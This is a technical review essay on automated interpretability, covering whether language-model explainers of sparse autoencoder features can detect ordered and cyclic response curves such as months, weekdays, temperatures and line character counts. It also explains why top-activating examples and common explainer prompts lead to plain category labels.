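# Whether language-model explainers can detect ordered and cyclic structure in feature activations

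## Features, explainers and the two kinds of structure

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another. The describing model reads texts that activate a particular part and writes a short description of what they have in common. Researchers adopted this method because a large model can have millions of such parts, far more than people can label by hand. The descriptions usually name a category, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s", two examples from the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

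A category name sometimes leaves out most of what is interesting. In a hypothetical but realistic case, part of a model responds to the names of months. "Month names" and "month names, strongest in January, falling smoothly to July, rising again to December" are both true descriptions of it, but only the longer one lets a reader work out that March gets a stronger response than May, or that December belongs next to January. Which inputs would lead a language model to write the longer description?

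### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, which is its internal state at that point in the text. This state depends on the preceding words as well as the token, so "May" in a date and "May" in a surname produce different states.

A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose response to each token is a single number. That number is the feature's activation. The obvious candidates for features are the model's own neurons, but neurons often respond to things that have nothing to do with each other. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse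 autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In their main example the dictionary had 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. The half of the autoencoder that computes the activations is the encoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c)$$

Here $x$ is the internal state and $f$ is the list of activations, one per feature. The formula subtracts a fixed offset $b$ from the state, then compares the result with each row of the table $W$, which has one row per feature. The comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, giving a large total when the two point the same way. The formula then adds $c$, a constant for each feature, which works as a threshold when it is negative. Finally, ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.

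The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the state by adding up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so nearly all activations are zero at any token. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time.

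The formula allows a feature's activation to be zero or any positive number, and the size of the activation carries information. For example, one feature that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script. Arabic tokens made up 25% of the tokens on which it was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. This grading is not an order, because Arabic script has no first and last value. The strength of the response seems to follow how clearly a token belongs to the category. The January feature is a stronger case of order because its activation follows the calendar.

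### How a description comes about

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started the practice by having GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons. Most later work follows the same outline, which Paulo and colleagues divide into three steps. Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature is active. They then show some of those texts to the explainer, the language model that writes the description. Finally, they score the description, for instance by checking whether another model can use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

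The texts in the middle step are often the top-activating examples, those on which the feature's activation is highest. The resulting explanation tends to be a category label, which describes the inputs a feature responds to but not how the response varies among them. This fault has been known since the method was introduced. The credits of Bills and colleagues record who first noticed that the explanations were overly broad, and Feldhus and Kopf still listed the same fault two and a half years later.

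### Ordered variables, cyclic variables and response curves

An ordered variable is a quantity whose values run from a first to a last, such as temperature, age or position in a line of text. A cyclic variable is one whose last value is next to its first, such as month, weekday or hour of the day. Ordinary arithmetic can give wrong answers for cyclic variables. The midpoint between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. is midnight, but the average of 23 and 1 is 12, which is noon. A list of months has to begin somewhere, and starting with January is a convention.

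A feature's response curve is a plot of its activation against the value of such a variable. To draw one, a researcher runs the model on a sweep, which is an ordered set of inputs that differ only in the value of the variable. Neuroscientists call the same plot for nerve cells a tuning curve, and some interpretability papers also use that name. Four shapes of response curve matter here.

A curve is flat within a category when the activation is about the same for every value in the category and zero outside it. If the month feature were flat, "month names" would describe it completely. A monotone curve only rises or only falls as the variable increases; a feature that is more active for higher temperatures in the text would have one. A single-peaked curve rises to a maximum at one value and falls on both sides. A periodic curve repeats at a fixed interval. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept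 Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports periodic features for calendar years, which activate at ten-year intervals on years with the same final digit.

The January feature falls under two of these headings, depending on how it is plotted. Around the circle of the year it has a single peak, and over several consecutive years it forms a wave with a period of twelve months. Listed in the usual order, from January to December, it looks like neither, because the response starts high, falls, and ends high. If the list starts in July, the same values form a hill. Someone who overlooks this could easily describe the feature as responding to two separate groups of months, one at each end of the year. The wrap-around test therefore checks that the response at the end of the list matches the response at its start, which is required of a cycle but not of a temperature feature.

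### Structure in one feature and structure across several

The encoder formula is enough to show how a single feature could come to have the January curve. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the internal states for the twelve months lie in calendar order around a circle, both in GPT-2 and in the larger Mistral 7B. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the circle is perfect, and number the months from January = 0, so that each is 30° further round than the one before. Comparing the points of a circle with a fixed row of $W$ gives a cosine. The activation for month $m$ is then

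$$f(m) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\cos(30^\circ \times (m - m_0)) + k\big)$$

where $m_0$ is the month at the peak, $A$ measures how well the row lines up with the plane of the circle, and $k$ collects all the constants.

If $k$ is larger than $A$, the feature is active all year and traces the whole January curve. As $k$ falls, ReLU cuts off more of the curve. At $k = 0$, the feature is active in five months, January and the two months on each side. At $k = -A/2$ it is active in three months, and at $k = -0.9A$ only in January.

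In that last case the response curve has a single spike, and "January" is an accurate and complete description. The model still represents the calendar, but it does so through a set of features, roughly one for each month, whose peaks follow one another around the year. No explainer could discover this order from the activations of one feature, because they do not contain it. The two kinds of structure are therefore the shape of a single feature's response curve and the relationship among several features, which is visible only when they are compared.

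Current autoencoders lean towards the second kind. Two broad features could cover a whole circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every month, which the penalty on activity discourages. Many narrow features, each active for a small stretch of the circle, incur a smaller penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, picked out 77 features in Mistral-7B by their response to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the set's total activation on those words. Engels and colleagues had to group features with similar directions and rebuild the internal states from one group at a time before they could see the circle. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the group as a whole carries geometric meaning, and warn that anyone who inspects its features one at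 a time may miss that meaning or, worse, infer a false one.

The two kinds can also occur together. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They found ten features with smooth curves, each covering its own range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. An explainer with the right inputs could find the peak of any one feature, but learning that the model has a running count from the start of a line to its end requires all ten. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the single curved line they trace out as two valid descriptions of the same thing.

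The word "feature" can mislead because it has more than one meaning in this literature. Engels and colleagues call the entire circle of months one multi-dimensional feature. When "feature" is reserved for something that gives a single number per token, the circle is usually called a representation manifold, meaning a low-dimensional curve or surface on which the model's internal states for one concept appear to lie.

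### What a category label gets wrong

People use descriptions to predict what a feature will do on texts they have not tried. A person given only a category label would predict about the same response for every member of the category, which is wrong at most values of an ordered or cyclic feature. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. T-Tech wrapped long documents into 150-character lines and measured how each feature's average activation changed along the line. Feature 126269 peaks near character 62. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of such position features often sound plausible but miss their role in tracking position. Someone relying on a label that doesn't mention position would expect about the same activation at characters 20, 62 and 120.

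This sort of mistake is harder to catch than an ordinary wrong label. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary case, a feature whose published label was English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't" but has zero activation on "won't" and "don't", so a couple of test sentences refuted the label. The January feature, by contrast, is active on every month name, so the label "month names" passes any test that checks only whether the feature responds.

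One can argue that passing is good enough. Paulo and colleagues hold that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Features are inactive on almost all text, they reason, so most of the variation in a feature's activation comes from whether it is active at all. One could therefore capture most of the variation by predicting the average active value for the right inputs and zero for the rest. This holds even for a steeply graded feature. Suppose that $k = A$ in the formula above, so that the activation falls along a cosine from its January peak to exactly zero in July, and that all months are equally common and month names are rare. Predicting the average for every month name then accounts for two thirds of the variance over all text. The remaining third comes from differences between months, which contain the calendar structure.

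How much that third matters depends on how the label is used. "Month names" is good enough for a rough index of which features relate to dates. But if an engineer relies on the label to build a month-name detector that triggers at half the activation measured on "January", then on the same idealised feature it will miss every mention of May through September.

Labels mostly get intermediate values wrong, and what counts as intermediate depends on the variable. A text can mention 37.5 degrees, which lies between 37 and 38, but there may be nothing between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very early" and "very late" push the internal state for a weekday towards the neighbouring day, which suggested a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts but found them small. Clock times caused shifts of at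 most about 6 degrees, while adjacent days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. The weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

Nobody has run the same tests on months, though different results would be a little surprising. If the results are the same, a smooth fall from January to July can only mean that the values for February to June decrease in order. There would be no additional response at a point halfway between March and April for a description to get right or wrong.

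## What ordered and cyclic responses look like in real features

The January feature is made up, and its response curve is smoother than most real ones. Several teams have measured response curves in working models, and their results show what a correct description must contain. A category name is enough for some features, but others need a range and a peak, a repeat interval, or even a second variable.

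### Temperatures, years and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues covered the most variables. They put 150 temperatures into a sentence of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and recorded the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, on the last token of each sentence. They did the same with 99 ages, 199 calendar years and 420 combinations of weekday and time. The states for temperatures and ages lie along a line, those for weekdays around a circle, and those for years along a helix, a coil like a spring.

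Every temperature sentence ends with the token "outside", so the differences among the 150 states come from a number three words earlier. A feature that follows temperature can therefore be active on a word that has nothing to do with heat, and no one could describe such a feature from the highlighted word alone.

To see how single features respond, they trained sparse autoencoders of five designs on the same layer. The designs differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. The standard design penalises activity, while the TopK design keeps only a fixed number of the highest activations at each token. Each autoencoder had roughly 33,000 or 66,000 features to represent a state of 4,096 numbers.

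In the plots of the top ten features for years, a typical feature responds to one part of the range, and its activation rises and falls smoothly there. The ranges of different features overlap. Most of the autoencoders also had the ten-year features already mentioned, which follow the last digit, and others that follow the decade. A decade feature and a last-digit feature identify a year only in combination.

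The last-digit features may only be detecting tokens. Llama 3 has single tokens only for numbers up to 999 and splits longer ones from the left, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". The sentence for years ends with the year, so the recorded state belongs to the token "7". A feature that detects only this token would activate every ten years without any connection to the calendar. One could test this with prices or street numbers that also end in a separate "7". If the feature responds equally to those, "numbers ending in 7" is a better description than "years ending in 7".

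Periodic responses to numbers would not be surprising even without this quirk. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from three families all represent numbers as combinations of sine waves with the same 63 dominant frequencies. A decoder based on such waves could recover numbers from ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models they tried. They studied whole internal states, so their results don't show how many individual features are periodic. But any feature whose direction picks up one of these waves would have a periodic response curve even for a quantity that isn't cyclic, so a periodic curve doesn't prove that the variable is cyclic.

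For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues drew a map instead of curves. They sampled points from the space around the weekday states, ran each point through an autoencoder and coloured it by its most active feature. Each region on the map corresponds to a single day, although the borders depend on the autoencoder's design. "Tuesday" would almost fully describe the feature that dominates the Tuesday region. It might leave something out, because the map shows only the strongest feature at each point, and a Tuesday feature could still be weakly active on Monday.

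### Three ways to divide a curve among features

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve or circle: compact capture, shattering and dilution. A single feature's response curve differs among the three, and the differences are easiest to see on the idealised circle of months.

In compact capture, the autoencoder uses the smallest group of features that can do the job, and the whole group is active for every value. A circle lies in a plane, so two features are enough:

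$$f_1(m) = A\cos(30^\circ \times m) + k, \qquad f_2(m) = A\sin(30^\circ \times m) + k$$

Here $m$ is the month number, with January = 0, and $k \ge A$ so that neither activation drops below zero. The first feature has the complete January curve, and the second has the same curve with its peak in April. Identifying a month takes both features, because the January feature has the same activation in March and November. For a variable whose states lie on a straight line, one feature with a monotone curve would be enough. Compact capture is the only one of the three arrangements in which a single feature's description could convey the order of all the values.

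In shattering, each feature covers its own small region, and about one feature is active at a time. Each feature's response curve is a spike or a narrow hill, so a name such as "January" describes the feature correctly.

In dilution, several features are active at each value, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. There are many more features than the shape requires, often ten times as many. Each feature's activation peaks and falls off over a range of values, and other features have nearly the same response. A correct description gives the peak and the range but should not imply that the feature is the model's only detector for that range.

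The arrangements also differ in which features are active together, and methods for grouping features use this difference. In compact capture, all pairs are active together, and in shattering, they exclude each other. In dilution, some pairs are active together and others exclude each other.

The arrangement depends partly on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each point combined four of 48 known shapes, such as circles, helices and line segments. Autoencoders limited to about four active features came closest to compact capture. Tighter limits forced unrelated shapes to share features, while looser limits led to redundant features.

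The autoencoders for Llama mostly used 64 to 256 features at a time, and they diluted each shape across many features. When each shape was rebuilt by adding its most useful features one at a time, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies. This result is an average over many variables and designs, so an individual feature's response may still be a spike or close to a full wave.

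Different autoencoders also divide the same curve in different ways. Across autoencoder designs, the directions of individual features matched poorly, but the positions along a curve that the features jointly encode matched well. A feature with a particular response curve in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another dictionary for the same layer.

### Counting the characters in a line

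The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues has the clearest curves for a family of neighbouring features. Character count is a convenient variable because every token in a text has one. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. Their features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Its dictionary had ten million features.

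The researchers first noticed two of the ten features on a single word of a single prompt. To find the rest, they averaged each feature's activation at every character count and kept the features whose average varied strongly and smoothly. Each feature is active over a range of counts. These ranges get wider towards the end of the line, and at most counts two of the features are active. The overlap is useful because a feature's activation rises and then falls, so the same activation can occur at two different counts. A feature with a range of 35 to 55 reaches half its peak activation once on the way up and once on the way down. The next feature's activation, which starts at about 45, shows which side of the peak the count is on.

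The model also uses the count. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count-dependent part of the state with its average for a different count, the model's prediction of a line break changed to match that count.

The dictionary's features for the character count have overlapping response curves, each of which rises and then falls as the count increases. A standard method, the linear probe, would not have revealed this. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, fitted to predict some quantity. For the character count it accounts for 98.5% of the variance, which could wrongly suggest a feature whose activation grows steadily along the line. The probe's success shows that the count can be recovered from the state, but it doesn't show how individual features respond to the count.

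Faint secondary rises in a feature's activation can also mislead an explainer. Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each count from 1 to 150. Each probe's response peaks near its own count, falls on both sides, and rises again faintly further out. They call this ringing. It happens because the model packs 150 counts into about six dimensions while keeping neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct. They got the same pattern from a simulation in which points on a sphere attract their neighbours and repel all other points. The directions of the ten features show ringing too. In a feature, the encoder's threshold can cut off the faint rise, but where one survives, an explainer could easily report a second range of counts, which would describe the activation accurately but give a misleading picture of its cause.

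Other features in the same model are active near the end of a line, however long the next word is. Still others predict the line break and are active only if the next word will not fit, so their activation depends on how that word's length compares with the space left. A response curve for the space alone would mix long and short words and show a gradual rise, even though the real rule is fairly sharp.

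None of this was apparent from the texts that activated the features. Gurnee and colleagues report dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, with no obvious differences between them until the researchers ran the model on the artificially wrapped texts.

Open models have similar features. T-Tech found that the peaks of the 20 features that vary most with position cover almost the whole line in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. The curves in GPT-2 are less clean, with more of the activity near the ends of the line. GPT-2 models of various sizes also predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 71% to 78% for the Gemma-2 models.

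### The circle of weekdays

Weekdays are the best available test of what "cyclic" should mean, because researchers have examined the same circle in several ways. Engels and colleagues showed that models use it to calculate. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B completed 29. During the calculation, the researchers moved the model's internal state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the state with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the complete state from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have a cyclic arrangement without being able to do the arithmetic.

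Whether anything lies between the days is a separate question. Engels and colleagues noted that their first plots show the seven days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Their evidence for intermediate points comes from a plot of states from layer 30 of Mistral, which shows the shifts for "very early" and "very late", and from a similar plot for "morning" and "evening".

Gupta and colleagues argue that a circle is continuous only if states between the days occur in real text and affect the model as intermediate values would. In experiments mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, they did not find that either condition held.

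The researchers first measured sensitivity, which is how much a small change to the model's state affects later computation. Earlier work had found that states produced by real text tend to lie where sensitivity is low. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the average layer 2 states for the seven days of the week, moved along it in equal increments, and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days and larger between them, so the model's behaviour changed in steps. When they made the same changes at layer 28, close to the output, its behaviour changed smoothly. A smooth change in behaviour after a late intervention is therefore weak evidence for a continuous circle.

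This effect is clear in Llama and Mistral but barely exists in GPT-2 XL. Along the circle, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. In a measure that covers all directions, the ratios were 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL.

The experiments with clock times are more persuasive because they use real sentences. The model represents the time of day in a sentence like "It was 9 pm on Monday", but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within that plane, the time of day shifts the representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather shift it by roughly as much.

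Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to test which of these directions the model uses. Moving around the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but a shift of the same size along the separate direction for early and late times made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Even a small shift can look convincing in a response curve. Suppose an idealised Wednesday feature lies on an even circle, with $k = 0$. Tuesday is 51.4 degrees away, so its activation is 62% of the peak. If an early hour shifts the state 6.3 degrees towards Monday and a late hour shifts it equally far towards Wednesday, the activation rises from 53% to 71% during Tuesday. An explainer that saw this rise could reasonably write that the feature tracks time continuously through the week. It would need a control such as "rainy Tuesday" to find out that other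 phrases can move the activation by a similar amount.

The space between two days might also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the balance between the days. As the balance became more even, the state moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line from one of the two days. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than in a sentence that committed to one day. The result was clear for days two or three apart, but adjacent days are too close together to give a clear result. A Monday feature could therefore be less active when a sentence is uncertain about the day than when it is firm, and this graded response would not reflect calendar order.

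In the last experiment, the researchers looked for intermediate states in natural text, using 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday. Some states do fall in the gaps between days, because the states for any one day are scattered with a typical radius of 0.65, on a scale where the circle has radius 1 and neighbouring days are 0.90 apart. Most of this scatter comes from the preceding text, which moves all seven days in the same direction. To show this, the researchers replaced the weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters.

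The gaps are therefore empty only after a correction that an autoencoder does not make. A Wednesday feature's activation is computed from the uncorrected state, so its activation on the word "Wednesday" could vary considerably from one document to another. A fair comparison between days has to use the same sentence for each day.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of naturally occurring states, and that the high sensitivity between days could depend on how they drew the curve through the seven points. Part of the sensitivity pattern comes from the weekday names among the model's possible outputs. When they excluded those names, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. Most importantly, they tested only weekdays, which have just seven values, and left continuous variables such as colour to later work.

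### How a circle can come from word statistics

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that patterns in the training text can be enough to make a model arrange the days in a circle, even if nothing lies between them. They trained a small autoencoder on Wikipedia passages, after reducing each passage to a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. These lists have no word order, dates or explicit information about time. But January shares passages with December and February more often than with August, and the other months also appear more often with their neighbours.

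The autoencoder had to fit the 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. It saved space by giving similar directions to words that tend to occur together, and the months formed a circle in calendar order. A statistical analysis of the raw word lists, without any neural network, gives the same circle. Seasonal words line up with their months, so "December" helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". With more dimensions, the months become independent of each other and the circle disappears.

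Prieto and colleagues contrast this with cases where a network does represent a quantity. They trained another small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Every pair of cities appeared together equally often, so word co-occurrence could not have produced a map, but the network still learned one. A probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest, accounting for 98% of the variance. This is good evidence for a continuous variable, because the probe put cities it had not been fitted to in the right places between those it had.

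The word-list autoencoder is far simpler than a language model, so it shows how the circles in Llama or Mistral could have arisen, but not whether they did arise that way. A statistical origin would be compatible with the finding that models calculate with the weekday circle, because a model could have learned the circle from word statistics and then used it.

### Order and intermediate values as separate claims

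Cyclic order and continuous variation are different properties, and evidence for one is not enough for a description to assert the other. Suppose a feature is most active on "Sunday" and about half as active on "Saturday" and "Monday". The description "Weekday names, strongest on Sunday, weaker on the days either side" is a claim about order around a cycle, and seven sentences, one for each day, are enough to check it. Sunday is a helpful example because its neighbours are near opposite ends of a list that starts with Monday. A narrow Wednesday feature is inactive at both ends of that list, so its curve would look the same whether or not the week wrapped around.

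The description "tracks the time of the week" makes a stronger claim. It predicts that changing early Sunday to late Sunday moves the response closer to Monday's, and by more than mentioning the weather would. The evidence on weekdays is against this.

For character counts, the bolder kind of description is justified because all the counts from 1 to 150 occur in the wrapped texts, the average states lie in order along a single curve, and the model's line breaks move when researchers substitute one count for another. If a description gives a range of 35 to 55 characters with a peak near the middle, a reader can reasonably use it to estimate the response at 41.

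## Why the strongest examples lead to a category label

An explainer can write "active from 35 to 55 characters, strongest near the middle" only if its input shows how the feature's activation changes with the character count. The input is usually a handful of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, with a request for a short phrase that fits them all. This favours a category label for four reasons: the texts come only from the top of the activation range, their wording changes along with the value the feature tracks, the prompt asks for what they share, and values that don't activate the feature are missing. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other three.

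### What the explainer receives

In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced the method that later work followed. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues summarise it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any token. GPT-4 received each excerpt with one token per line and each token's activation beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10.

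*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints the version of the prompt that the website Neuronpedia uses. GPT-4 had to "summarize in a single sentence what the neuron is looking for" by completing the phrase "the main thing this neuron does is find". Before that, it saw three solved examples, whose answers were all categories: "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", "words related to physical medical conditions" and "phrases related to community".

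The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI shows the explainer more texts and chooses them differently, drawing 40 texts of 32 tokens each from several levels of activation. Special marks surround the active tokens, and a list after each text gives their activations. The main instruction is "Simply describe the text features that are common in the examples", and a later one is "Keep your interpretations short and concise".

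Neuronpedia, which publishes features of open models with their labels, offers several labeling methods. Its version of the EleutherAI pipeline leaves out the sampling across activation levels and the activation values. It uses the 20 strongest texts and only marks the tokens above 60% of the feature's maximum.

The site has also moved towards shorter labels. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that full sentences are slow to read and take up space on the screen. The new method cut one label from 23 words to "sounds". It also gives the explainer the tokens that the feature most strongly pushes the model to predict next, and the tokens that come right after the token where the feature is most active in each text. This improves labels for features that are about the next token. For one feature, the next token was always "8", and the new method labelled it "say 8"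 where the older one had given "citation numbers".

A related method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives fewer instructions and relies more on the explainer's ability. Some of its labels are the explainer's entire reasoning, apparently saved by mistake, and they reveal much of the prompt. In one, the explainer restates its task as finding a pattern in four lists and describing it in 3 to 20 words. The lists contain the strongest tokens, the tokens right after them, the strongest texts and the likely next tokens, but apparently no activations. Another label quotes the rule "Just say the pattern itself".

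### Twenty texts from one end

If a feature's activation were the temperature in degrees Celsius divided by 40, its response curve from 0 to 40 degrees would be a straight line from 0 to 1. In a body of text with 1,000 mentions of temperature spread evenly over that range, the 20 strongest mentions would all be above 39.2 degrees, and their activations would span only 0.02. The five strongest, which are all that the 2023 method would use, would be above 39.8 degrees. On a scale of whole numbers up to 10, the activations within either set would differ by at most one step.

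No explainer could find the linear relationship between temperature and activation from these texts. "Temperatures near 40 degrees" and "extreme heat" both fit all twenty, but either label would lead a reader to expect no response at 20 degrees, where the activation is half the maximum. Adding more of the strongest examples barely helps, since even the top 100 include no temperature below 36 degrees.

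The activations this selection leaves out can matter a great deal to the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off one neuron at a time in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for about 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top half for 77%. These percentages won't carry over to features in a sparse autoencoder, which are active far less often than neurons in an image network, but they are a good reason not to assume that a feature's highest activations account for most of its effect.

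### Wording that changes with the value

The temperature example assumes that only the number affects the activation. In real text, 39 degrees tends to appear near words about heatwaves or fevers, and 2 degrees near words about frost or refrigerators. If these words also affect the activation, even slightly, they can determine which examples activate most strongly.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 mentions, again spread evenly over the scale, are in weather reports, and that being in a weather report adds 0.1 to the activation. The 20 strongest mentions are then all from weather reports, at 38.4 degrees and above. Temperature can change the activation by 1 and the type of text by only 0.1, but the explainer's 20 examples are all weather reports and include no cool days, so "Weather reports about extreme heat" would be a sensible answer.

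The closest real case is in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, where the interpretability company Goodfire summarizes work by Bhalla and colleagues. It describes two features that are active at opposite ends of one temperature curve, labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". A reader who saw only one of these labels would have no reason to suspect a temperature scale.

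Bhalla and colleagues obtained their temperature curve by changing only the number in a single sentence, which does not mention any effects of hot or cold weather. If the summary shows the same curve, the number was enough to activate both features, and the word "effects" in the labels probably came from the texts that the explainer read. The labels may still be fair to each feature, since each covers only part of the scale, but they omit where the response peaks and how quickly it falls. Goodfire does not give the prompt behind the labels, so we cannot tell how much of this was due to the selection of texts and how much to the prompt.

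Wording also affects comparisons between values. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature, given only its description. One feature in GPT-2 responds to weekday names in full sentences. People who read the description "days of the week" often wrote a single word, such as "Monday", and got only a weak response. Those who read "days of the week indicating specific events" wrote longer phrases and got stronger responses. If a collection of texts has "Monday" in a full sentence and "Tuesday" in a list, the difference between their activations is weak evidence of how the feature responds to the days themselves. This problem remains even when the texts cover every value.

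### A request for what the texts share

The length limit is probably not the main problem. The full description of the January feature, including its fall to July and rise to December, takes 13 words, and Neuronpedia allows 20. A limit of one or two words would be too short for such a description, and many recent labels are about that short, such as "Time words" and "numbers and counts" from Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method. The older and wordier method, *oai_token-act-pair*, produced "mentions of length measurements, often in inches, feet, miles, km, or metres", which is long enough to describe an order but gives only units. Times, counts and lengths are all ordered quantities, although these features may not respond to them in order.

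The instruction to describe what the examples have in common is a bigger problem. Order lies in how the examples differ, so an explainer that follows the instruction exactly will leave it out.

One of the solved examples from Paulo and colleagues leaves a trend in the activations out of its final answer. The example contains three idioms with their activations; in "over the moon", for instance, "over" has 5 and "moon" has 9. In a version of the prompt with step-by-step reasoning, the solution includes the observation that activations are highest for the more common idioms, but the final answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." An explainer that imitates this would identify a trend and then omit it from its explanation. Paulo and colleagues did not use the step-by-step version in their main experiments, but the shorter version has the same final answer.

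The 2023 prompt creates a different problem by assigning a meaning to the numbers: "The higher the activation value, the stronger the match." An explainer that follows this definition will treat a low activation on "July" as a poor match for the category, so it has no reason to consider July's place in the year.

Some labels do mention strength. Two Neuronpedia labels concern the name "Max". One reads "mentions of the name 'Max' with varying degrees of intensity", and the other includes "especially with a high activation value". Neither indicates what the intensity varies with.

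Two studies found that adding activations to the explainer's prompt makes little difference. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same excerpts. Another model predicted activations from each description, and they scored the description by how well those predictions correlated with the real activations. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens scored 0.212 on average. A version that also highlighted those tokens and gave their activations scored 0.197, and the original 2023 format scored 0.172. With GPT-4, the differences were not significant. Paulo and colleagues tested whether another model could use the descriptions to pick out activating texts. Its median accuracy was 0.74 when the explainer's prompt included activations and 0.73 when it didn't.

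Activations may still help an explainer find an order. Lee and colleagues took their excerpts from the top of the range, where the numbers contain almost no information about order. The accuracy test that Paulo and colleagues used covers only whether a text activates the feature, so including a correct order in a description would not raise its score. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also much weaker than current models, and GPT-4 already coped with the extra numbers. A better test would keep the texts and activations fixed and change the request from "what do these have in common?" to "how does the response change among these?"

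### Values that get no response

For temperature, the missing zeros hide almost nothing, because the activation is zero only at 0 degrees. They matter much more for a feature that is inactive over large parts of a scale. Imagine a feature that responds to the years from 1900 to 1999 according to

$$f(y) = \max\big(0, \cos(2\pi(y - 1983)/10)\big)$$

The activation is 1 in every year that ends in 3. It is 0.81 one year away, 0.31 two years away, and 0 in the remaining years, which make up half the century.

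If each year occurs once, the ten strongest examples are 1903, 1913 and so on up to 1993, all with the same activation. Here the top examples do reveal the ten-year interval, and "years ending in 3" describes them perfectly. But that description implies that 1984 gets no response, when its activation is 0.81. A feature that responds only to the final digit 3 would have the same top ten. The real ten-year features that Bhalla and colleagues found could be of either type, and a list of their strongest years would not show which.

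Neuronpedia's four lists would leave out even more. Some models split numbers into single digits, so the list of strongest tokens would be "3" repeated ten times. An explainer told to state only the pattern might well label the feature "3".

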